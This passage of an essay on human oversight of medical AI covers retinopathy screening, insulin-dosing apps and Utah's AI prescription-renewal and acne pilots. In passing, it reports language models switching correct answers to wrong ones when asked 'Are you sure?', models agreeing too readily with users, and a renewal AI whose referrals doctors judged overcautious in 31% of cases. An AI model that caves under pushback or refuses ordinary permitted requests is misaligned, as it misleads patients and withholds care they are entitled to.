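The AI system cannot simply review itself. *A Relational Framework* reports a test of ten large language models on written medical cases, in which researchers asked the models "Are you sure?" without giving them new information. Overall accuracy fell because the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A proper reconsideration means checking the inputs and the evidence independently.

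Protecting a patient's choice also requires someone with the power to change the outcome. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people express their point of view about certain automated decisions, but *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* notes that this right does not oblige anyone to act on what the patient says. Montanari Vergallo and colleagues want patients to be able to send comments to a designated employee, who would examine the decision and could amend it. For clinical decisions, that employee would often have to be a clinician, who would need to be available when a patient objects but would not need to approve every decision in advance.

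### Clinicians have values too

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci (2019) replied to McDougall that doctors have always ranked treatments and framed choices, and that people should have worried about this long before computers did it. The obstetrician in *Montgomery*, for example, kept quiet about a risk to steer women away from caesareans. McDougall herself accepts that few health-care providers consistently try to involve patients in decisions.

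Di Nucci hopes that the supposed neutrality of algorithms will help. A ranking by survival is not neutral, as the two-treatment example shows, but software has one advantage over doctors, because its developer can publish its goal for anyone to criticise. Doctors' preferences vary, and a doctor may not be aware of her own.

Di Nucci also objects that McDougall criticises one version of one product. He thinks that nothing prevents a system from taking a patient's values into account, and that machine learning is better placed to do this than overworked oncologists are. McDougall partly agrees. She calls for "value-flexible" AI, which would let each patient's priorities determine the ranking. She points to an urban planning simulation whose designers let people with conflicting values judge the same proposals by their own standards.

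A value-flexible system could ask about the patient's values and reorder the list of treatments without a clinician. It might ask the woman with cancer, "How many months in full health would be worth as much to you as 24 months on treatment A?" If she answers 17 and agrees with the average score for B, treatment A beats the 16.2 months for B, and the software can reorder the list immediately.

Di Nucci warns that once a system mixes the patient's values into its calculations, its advice may become harder to understand and stop being purely medical. One solution would be to display the medical facts separately from advice based on her values. The patient would first see how long people live on each treatment and what side effects they have. She would see a ranking only after saying what matters to her, with a note on how different answers would change it.

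Her answer may not deserve so much weight. Someone who types "17" on the afternoon of her diagnosis may have misunderstood the question, or her son may be typing for her. Koliou and colleagues hold that a clinician has to assess whether a patient is capable of deciding and is deciding freely, because a chatbot cannot establish this. That is a good reason to involve a clinician in serious decisions, though a hurried one can also fail to notice that the son is answering.

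There is less support for the idea that patients can discuss their values only with a human. Koliou and colleagues describe a randomised British study in which participants judged an imaginary consent conversation. Of those who read that AI had supported it, 87.6% thought the consent valid. Satisfaction was only 59.5%, against more than 93% when the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon. People apparently liked the AI version less but did not think it made the consent invalid. However, they were reading about someone else's treatment and might feel differently about their own.

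### Predicting what a patient would choose

Some researchers would go further and have AI predict a patient's values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and colleagues proposed adapting a language model to an individual patient, using material such as her writing and medical records. If she could no longer decide for herself, the model would estimate which treatment she would have chosen.

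This idea has some appeal when the patient is unconscious. Her doctors cannot ask her what she wants, so they have to rely on an earlier written statement, if she made one, or on what her relatives think she would want. Relatives can be wrong, or can confuse her wishes with their own. Even an imperfect predictor would be useful if it were more accurate than their guesses or helped them guess better. Whether it would do either needs to be tested.

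Predicting what a patient wants is much harder to justify when she is awake. If 80% of women of her age and background would prefer treatment B, a system that assumed they all did would impose the majority's values on the other 20%. Koliou and colleagues say that AI should not infer values from demographic data. A personalised predictor would avoid this mistake, but it might learn what she thought when she was well, and serious illness changes people's minds.

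Even an accurate prediction of a patient's choice is not the patient's own decision. A surgeon who correctly guesses that a patient would agree to an operation, and performs it without asking, has not obtained consent. If a patient can speak, a predictor should at most be used to help decide what to ask them about.

### Oversight for safety and oversight for autonomy

An AI system might recommend treatment A, which a doctor then has to approve. She checks the dose, the blood results and the patient's other drugs, finds nothing wrong, and signs. She has done everything that safety requires, but she has never spoken to the patient, who would have chosen treatment B. More time with the record would not have helped her, because treatment A was not an error and the record does not mention the patient's preference.

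Prior review protects the patient's choice only if the reviewer talks to the patient, or at least knows what he has said he wants, and is willing to change the recommendation because of it. Otherwise it only helps with safety. Assistive AI leaves more room for choice because a doctor still makes the decision, but that room is lost if she just reads out the AI's top-ranked option. After-the-fact review can help if the treatment is reversible. For example, a doctor who calls the day after a prescription can still ask whether the patient wants to continue.

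Auditing a sample of records is purely a safety measure. If the auditors also telephoned some of the patients and asked whether the treatment fitted what they wanted, the audit could also check for Debrabander and Mertes' value-congruence. If many patients on treatment A had wanted B, the clinic would know that its system gave too much weight to length of life, and could correct it.

A clinic could also protect choice without having a clinician look at each decision. Its software could ask patients what they want, and patients who disagree could turn to a clinician. This protects only people who understand that they have a choice and are willing to speak up. It works better for minor or easily reversed decisions than for a choice between A and B.

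The two kinds of oversight are also needed at different points. A safety check may be worth making at every prescription renewal, because kidneys can fail at any time. A conversation about values matters most when a patient first chooses between treatments, and again when something important changes. The man with the blood-pressure tablets had that conversation three years ago and may not need it every ninety days. But if his kidney result means choosing between a lower dose and a different drug, someone should ask him which he prefers before changing the prescription.

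## The case for letting AI act alone on limited tasks

Suppose the man who takes blood-pressure tablets asks for more on a Friday, when he has two days' supply left. This time his kidneys are fine. His doctor reaches the request on Wednesday and approves it. Her review did not change the prescription, but he went without treatment for two days while he waited for it.

Supporters of autonomous AI count care missed because of long waits as a harm. It is easy to overlook because a patient who gives up waiting usually leaves no record, whereas a wrong prescription does and sometimes leads to a lawsuit. Even Bressman, who objects to Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals with the company Doctronic, accepts that renewing stable long-term prescriptions is less risky than diagnosing disease and is well suited to automation (*AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, 2026).

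Review can also make decisions worse. The reviewer in the earlier example corrects half of an AI system's errors. If she overturned 2% of its correct decisions instead of 1%, she would raise a 2% error rate to almost 3%, and every patient would have to wait for her review.

Clinician review takes time even when the reviewer never overrules a correct decision. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) cites research in which physicians spent considerable time checking even good AI drafts of clinical documents because they remained accountable for them.

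The strongest examples involve patients who would otherwise not see a clinician at all.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Patients often notice nothing until they have lost some vision, so British and American guidelines recommend screening every year or two. In many programmes a health worker photographs the eyes and a trained person grades the images. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Crew, Reidy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cost of this skilled labour limits how many people a programme can screen, and that slow grading causes distress and delays treatment.

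Fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations on the recommended schedule, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, and large campaigns over 15 years had not raised the figure.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, does the grading without a trained reader. After four hours of training, an ordinary member of the clinic's staff can take the four photographs it needs of the patient's retinas. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the photographs are clear and cover the right area. If the operator cannot get usable photographs, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils. A second algorithm looks for signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into one result.

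The system reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the images are too poor to tell. Patients with detected disease go to an eye specialist, who will discover any false alarm. Patients with no detected disease normally return for screening a year later, and nobody checks for missed disease in the meantime. The system therefore makes the final decision only about who does not need a specialist, which is why Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, as the measure of safety.

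Researchers tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. For comparison, expert photographers took wider images and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the system detected 173 of them. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, the researchers estimated that the system detected 87.2% of such cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients (its specificity). Their targets were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target.

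The system detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. It could not grade the images of 33 others, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic cannot treat an unusable image as a negative result.

The system missed 25 of 198 patients, but specialists may miss a larger share, which would weaken the case for having one look as well. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining eyes directly, detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard, though the comparison is rough because those studies involved different patients. The trial's authors also list IDx, the system's maker, among their affiliations, which makes results from elsewhere more valuable. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that a competing system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral in 30,405 screening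 episodes in England.

### Does it get more people examined?

An accurate test helps only if people take it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. One group had an autonomous AI eye examination during a visit to the diabetes clinic. The other received a referral to an eye-care provider and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 patients in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group.

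The 100% figure is less surprising given that patients in the AI group were examined on the spot. A clinic that photographed everyone's eyes and sent the pictures to a human grader might have matched it. The trial is good evidence for examining patients where they already are, but weaker evidence that AI has to do the grading.

Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of the patients whom the AI flagged went on to see an eye-care provider, compared with 22% of the referral group. But the flagged patients had just been told that they had eye disease, while the referral group had been told only that they were due for a check. A retina specialist who reviewed the images put the system's specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients did not have the disease. The system did not have US clearance for people this young.

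A trial in Rwanda comes closer to isolating what the AI adds. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes how researchers used AI to screen 827 people with diabetes, then randomised the 275 who needed a referral to receive either the AI result immediately or referral advice later, after a human had graded their images. In the first group, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), but it supports the claim that waiting for a human reader makes patients less likely to attend.

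To combine these figures roughly, suppose that 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that needs attention. If half of the 1,000 see an eye doctor who never misses a case, the doctor finds 50. If a clinic photographs all 1,000 and the AI detects 87% of cases, it flags 87 of the 100. If 64% of those 87 then see a specialist, 56 get the care they need. A perfect AI system would raise that to 64, while getting every flagged patient to a specialist would raise it to 87. The inputs come from different populations, so the totals are only illustrative, but they suggest that the clinic would gain more by calling each flagged patient than by improving the software.

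The AI would also save specialists' time. At the trial's specificity, it would wrongly flag about 84 of the 900 people without the disease. Including those it flagged correctly, specialists would need to see roughly 170 of the 1,000 people screened, plus those with unusable images.

### Automated insulin dosing

People who take insulin have to keep adjusting the dose. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Too much can make them lose consciousness the same day.

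An automated insulin pump handles part of a patient's insulin dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to a controller, which predicts the coming glucose level and adjusts how much insulin the pump delivers. At one adjustment every five minutes, the controller would make 288 a day, too many for a clinician to approve individually. The clinician prescribes the system and can review the records later. If the controller gives slightly too much insulin, the sensor soon detects the fall in glucose and the controller can reduce the next dose.

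The FDA reports that people with type 2 diabetes had better blood-sugar control while using one such controller, SmartAdjust, than before the study, with no serious adverse events related to the technology. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that they improved partly because they were in a study. The agency continues to clear newer controllers, including the Omnipod 6 algorithm in June 2026.

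Most people who take insulin inject it. On 28 September 2026, DreaMed Diabetes (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared MODI, its app for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin. The app uses glucose sensor data and insulin records to send dose recommendations to the patient's phone. No clinician has to enter the initial insulin settings or approve the changes. The app is available only on prescription, so a clinician still decides who gets it (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*).

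MODI is a borderline case of fully autonomous care. The software chooses the dose and no clinician approves it, but the patient injects herself and can decline. This gives her some protection if she knows enough to question a dose. The effects of a mistake also last longer than with a pump, because nobody can withdraw long-acting insulin once she has injected it.

DreaMed says that many patients go months between insulin adjustments, and MODI could shorten that gap. The announcement gives no trial results. The FDA cleared the app through its 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This does not require showing that patients do better than they would with a clinician adjusting their insulin. DreaMed Diabetes' *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes* describes a 13-week trial with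 102 planned participants, listed as still enrolling. The trial may reveal common safety problems, but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients do better with MODI than with a clinician.

Other insulin apps leave more to the clinician. For UpDoc, which the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, a clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The app then applies the rule without needing her approval each time. Approving these settings in advance takes far less of her time than approving every dose change, and she can still tailor the treatment to the patient.

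### The conditions supporters attach

Supporters usually want a narrow task, a measured error rate, a rule for passing cases to a clinician, monitoring after launch, and a maker who accepts liability.

Researchers can measure an AI's error rate when its task is narrow. IDx-DR can give only three results, and researchers can compare each with an expert's grading. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no single error rate, and its performance on kidney questions is a poor guide to how it handles chest pain. A measured error rate also applies only to the version tested. IDx-DR's developers locked the software before its trial. The FDA lets UpDoc's maker introduce certain changes without a new application, under a plan the agency reviewed beforehand, so someone has to make sure the app remains as safe after each change.

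UpDoc also shows what a handover rule can look like. The app limits how much the dose can change at once. If the patient reports a symptom that her treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention, without interpreting the symptom.

A handover rule can be so cautious that it sends doctors hundreds of harmless cases, leaving them less attention for the dangerous ones. Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest putting a stronger AI model between the first system and the doctor, to examine doubtful cases and pass on only the risky or unresolved ones. This saves doctors' time if the second model catches what the first one missed, but two models with similar training may miss the same things.

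Monitoring is harder without clinicians. A doctor who reviews every output notices some errors and can report them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that autonomous retinopathy screening loses this continual feedback. A clinic can replace some of it by having specialists re-examine a random sample of the patients whom the system cleared. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 cleared patients (4.3%) had the disease. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain about four missed cases, too few to distinguish a modest decline in performance from chance. A useful audit therefore needs many hundreds of patients, or several clinics that pool their results.

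The liability condition answers the argument from responsibility, which holds that someone must be answerable to the patient. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR assumes liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use it, and describes this arrangement as exceptional. It gives the maker a financial reason to prevent errors, which the maker can control far more than a nurse taking photographs can. But a contract between a maker and a clinic does not necessarily stop a patient from suing the clinic, and it is worth little if the maker goes bankrupt.

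### Granting autonomy in stages

Zabolotnii and colleagues propose three levels of autonomy for an AI system. At the first, it only watches for problems and alerts people. At the second, it makes recommendations, which humans review. At the third, it may act directly, but only on clearly defined tasks and under continuing supervision. It moves up only after it has proved reliable at the level below. The American Medical Association's October framework is based on the same idea.

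DreaMed's products followed a similar path. Advisor Pro sent insulin recommendations to physicians treating people with type 1 diabetes who used pumps, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for DreaMed Advisor Pro*. With endo.digital, a physician could approve, reject or change each recommendation before the patient received it, according to an FDA text reproduced by Innolitics. MODI omits this review. But MODI is cleared for people with type 2 diabetes who use injections, so a good record with Advisor Pro would not by itself show that MODI is safe for them.

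The amount of evidence needed to move up a level should depend on how rare serious errors must be. If reviewers check *n* decisions and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 decisions without a serious error, the rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such decisions. A short supervised period can therefore reveal that a system makes frequent mistakes, but it can't show that serious errors are rare.

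This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they tend to accept whatever the AI suggests, its record will overstate its accuracy, and it will gain autonomy because reviewers were inattentive. A clinic can avoid this by having clinicians decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer, then comparing their decisions with the AI's. This costs more than ordinary review, but the clinic only has to do it for a limited period.

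### Granting autonomy by licence

Bressman thinks generative AI needs a different approach to regulation. The FDA's rules for medical software developed from its rules for hardware such as pacemakers, and they work well for a program that reads one kind of scan. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, choose a dose and counsel patients about their disease, so it seems to Bressman more like a practitioner than a device. He and his colleagues therefore propose licensing such systems for supervised or independent practice.

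An AI system would have to show defined competencies before it could practise, and would face continued monitoring after that. Testers would need to measure directly whether it invents facts, agrees too readily with the user or gives different answers to the same question, because models can have these faults and still score well on medical exams. Bressman also wants a central authority, so that companies do not set their own benchmarks. He compares the present to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how widely medical schools differed in quality and led to common standards.

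The comparison with doctors has weak points. Examiners can test a doctor on a sample of her work because someone who handles those cases sensibly will probably handle similar ones sensibly too. A model may fail on a case that looks almost identical to one it got right, so a licensing test would need to include many small variations. Unlike a doctor, a model can also be replaced overnight, so the authority would have to decide which updates require a new test. Suspending a widely used model could leave thousands of people without care on the same day, whereas suspending a doctor affects only her own patients, so the authority might hesitate to suspend a model even when it should.

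Licensing can be combined with a staged approach. A new model could hold a licence for supervised practice, as a trainee doctor does, and later qualify to work independently on particular tasks. A licence would add little for a system as limited as IDx-DR, because the device review already tests its one skill.

### A narrow task does not make a narrow patient

Critics who accept all of these conditions can still object that a patient may have a disease the system does not look for. IDx-DR, for example, screens for retinopathy but not glaucoma. In the pivotal trial, 11 of the 819 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag 6 of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about 2 of those 6 had some form of glaucoma. The system also did not flag 13 patients with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. An eye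 doctor might have noticed some of these problems while looking for retinopathy.

Insulin dosing is a less obvious example. Failing kidneys clear insulin more slowly, so a dose that used to be right becomes too strong. A dosing app would detect the patient's falling glucose and correctly recommend less insulin, but nobody would have asked why she needed less, and her kidneys would keep failing.

Supporters can reply that critics are comparing the AI with a thorough doctor whom many patients never see. For someone who would otherwise have had no eye examination, a test for one disease is an improvement, even though it misses glaucoma. This reply fails if people who receive an all-clear stop going to the eye doctor. In the survey by Wolf and colleagues, 57% of the AI group said they were likely to choose an eye-care provider for their next examination, compared with 80% of the referral patients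 who had completed an examination. Only 15 referral patients answered, and the difference could be due to chance, but this is the right outcome to measure. A clinic can reduce the risk by telling patients which diseases the test does not cover.

It can also restrict who gets the AI. DreaMed's trial of MODI excludes people who are pregnant, have unstable or end-stage kidney disease, have recently taken steroids, or have had more than one severe episode of low blood sugar in the past six months. The investigator must also be confident that each participant can operate the devices. A clinician could apply similar criteria before prescribing the app and check them again at regular visits. This would protect patients with complicated conditions without the clinician approving every dose.

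A doctor who reviewed the AI's decisions in advance would often miss the same problems. If she approves insulin changes from a list of glucose readings, she has no more information about the patient's kidneys than the app does. She would need a blood test to find a kidney problem, and a clinic can schedule that test for every patient on the app. For blood-pressure tablets, the clinic could let the AI renew a prescription only if the patient has had a normal kidney test in the past year, and send all other requests to the doctor.

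## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah has tried granting AI autonomy in stages with real patients. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox. In the sandbox, the state agrees to suspend specified rules for a company for a limited time, under conditions and monitoring. For medical AI, the state's Division of Professional Licensing normally has to sign each agreement along with the AI office.

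Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. Nolla Health uses AI to write a patient's first prescription for acne. In both trials, doctors approve every prescription at first. If the AI does well, they check prescriptions only after it has issued them, and eventually check only a sample.

### How Doctronic handles a request

The procedure comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The state announced the service on 6 January 2026. A request goes through five steps:

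1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside identity service confirms who he is.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name is his.
3. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed, for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
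4. The AI asks why he takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in his health, and whether he has had the laboratory tests he was due.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor.

The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients see a notice about the AI before they consent to take part, and can ask for a doctor at any point. A renewal cost $4 at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

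The man with the blood-pressure tablets could pass all five steps with his kidney problem undetected. Surescripts would show which tablets he had collected, but not his laboratory results. If the AI asked whether he had had his blood test, he could truthfully say yes without knowing that the result was bad.

### Three phases of review

In phase one, a Utah-licensed doctor approves each prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the AI has issued it. In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's service therefore moves from prior review to fully autonomous care in phase two.

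Schedule B of the agreement, which contains the safety plan, lists what Doctronic must measure. In phase one, these measures include how many requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The schedule sets no required result for any of these, so the state has to judge whether the results are good enough. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, is stricter. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

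The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made phase one longer. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of drugs before that group can advance. The office must also approve each move.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but under the signed agreement doctors review all of them. A 10% check would leave nine in ten of the first autonomous renewals unreviewed.

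### The first five months

The state published results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

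Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and the first doctor agreed with about 66. About 2 of the 72 had neither doctor's approval. Of the 28 referrals, doctors thought about 19 were justified and 9 unnecessary.

The 97% figure is generous because the AI had two chances for a doctor to agree with it. The State of Utah defends the results in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the licensing board, by saying that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Even if that is true, neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% threshold, assuming the state measured agreement the same way for both companies.

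A more serious limitation is that the doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about something important, the reviewer would usually not have known about it either. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The American College of Physicians argued in a June letter that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

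About three months into the trial, the state reported no serious safety incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is reassuring about the AI and its reviewers together but is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

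Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. But Utah's AI office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious, doctors will need to review the new version.

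Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after launch, and no drug group is known to have moved to phase two since then. Doctors were approving all of the AI's prescription renewals when Becker's reported in January that it was renewing them "without physician involvement". The 12-month agreement ran out in late October 2026. At that point the AI office said it still had to decide on any continuation, and as of December it was unclear whether it had granted an extension.

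### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, asked for the immediate suspension of the trial in a letter dated 20 April. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

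The Associated Press dated the letter to March, according to The Insider's Russian summary of its story, *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. The letter itself is dated April, which is more reliable, and the state replied the next day. The March date may come from a board meeting that month at which Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, discussed the trial.

Boyd and the head of the licensing division refused to suspend it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. But they suggested that writing it outside a public meeting sidestepped Utah's open meetings law. They pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. A doctor still approved every refill, so they believed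 the program was already operating safely.

That was a good answer to the request for an immediate suspension, but it did not address the board's wider objection. If every refill needs a clinician's reassessment, phases two and three are unsafe however well phase one goes. The American College of Physicians raised this in its June letter when it objected to the plan to remove doctors' approval later.

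*Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program*, a paper by Gerke, Cohen and Parikh (2026) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined the trial. In a letter to the AI office, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cited this paper and one by Michelle Mello for the point that such trials start with doctors reviewing an initial set of cases and then move towards independent AI, with human review becoming "episodic rather than continuous".

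The board and the state may have been using different standards, with the board judging the AI against what doctors ought to do and the state against ordinary practice. The AI office replied to the board in a later memorandum that doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue, with limited attention to recent tests.

The two sides have since cooperated more. They set up a joint working group, and Nolla met the board before the state approved its trial.

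### Health records and riskier drugs

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published on 6 May, dealt with the information Doctronic lacked. A full health record can contain kidney results, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug, but a dispensing record does not reliably show any of these.

The office considered three options. Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. Under option B, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, but patients could decline and give a reason. Option C would change nothing.

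The office chose B. It feared that A would shut out the people the trial might help most, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also noted that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs from dispensing records alone. It conceded that the comparison is limited because local pharmacists may talk to patients in person and remember what they take. It also accepted that missing information matters most in managing long-term disease, which is what Doctronic does.

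The office also argued, less convincingly, that the list of about 190 drugs already excluded those for which a full record would matter most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included the diabetes drug metformin, and the office itself had written that kidney results are relevant to it. The office also proposed new laboratory checks for several other drugs on the list. Option B would work for the man with the blood-pressure tablets only if he agreed to share his record or take the appointment.

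The proposed rules for riskier drugs would involve clinicians at set intervals. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, planned procedures and interacting medicines, and would refer the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The patient would also see a doctor at about day 90, and a doctor would then review the treatment twice a year. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill and a visit at day 90.

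The office also wanted to drop flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones in some patients. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate that is used in headache tablets and can cause dependence.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's. Yet its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the AI office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice disclaimer and not to apply the cap to renewals in the trial. The office now reports that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry insurance or set aside their own money for claims.

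The agreement doesn't affect patients' right to sue, but the licensing division promised not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI renews prescriptions under the agreed terms. The division made a similar promise to any doctor who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient and serves only as the named prescriber.

This fits poorly with the AI office's assurance that a licensed physician stands behind every order. The doctor's name is on the prescription, but the division has agreed not to enforce several professional conduct rules against her for letting it be used. That is fair to a doctor who made no decision, but it means that her name protects the patient less than it appears to, and that a patient seeking compensation may have to rely mainly on the company and its insurer.

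Mello (2026), who is a member of the state's advisory group on health-care AI, criticised the trial in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries and warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after approval and faces less scrutiny than it did at first. The agreement gives some grounds for this concern, because it lets the AI office's director approve changes to the safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs.

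### Federal authority

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The FDA assessed IDx-DR before clinics could use it, but has not assessed Doctronic. In January the agency declined to comment on the trial, which it said was outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has over medical marijuana, or might later decide that the technology needs federal authorisation. Boyd said that Utah would take care of the state's side and that the FDA would work out its own position.

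According to The Insider's summary of the Associated Press story, the FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot but intends to take a restrained approach. This restraint lets the trial continue but doesn't settle whether it is lawful, and the FDA could change its approach later.

The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires a prescription to come from a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe the drug. Utah deals with this by issuing every AI prescription under a physician's name and licence. It is uncertain whether that satisfies the Act when the physician has not considered the case.

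The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would address the problem. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Utah's trials would meet at most the condition of state authorisation. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

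### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla's trial, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI assesses the patient and starts treatment. Stevens (2026) reported the same day, in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, that Utah was starting other trials, including one in physical therapy after childbirth.

In Utah's acne pilot, a patient fills in a medical questionnaire and photographs her face. The AI scores her acne and recommends a treatment. Patients check in weekly so that those who aren't improving can move to a clinician. The app costs about $5 a month (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

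The AI can choose from only eight medicines, all of them creams, gels or other treatments for the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). They include tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The agreement rules out pills, hormone treatments and isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug also known as Accutane. The AI must also turn away or refer anyone who:

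- is under 18
- has severe acne, meaning a score above 3.5 on a standard severity scale, or acne with deep nodules and cysts
- is pregnant or breastfeeding
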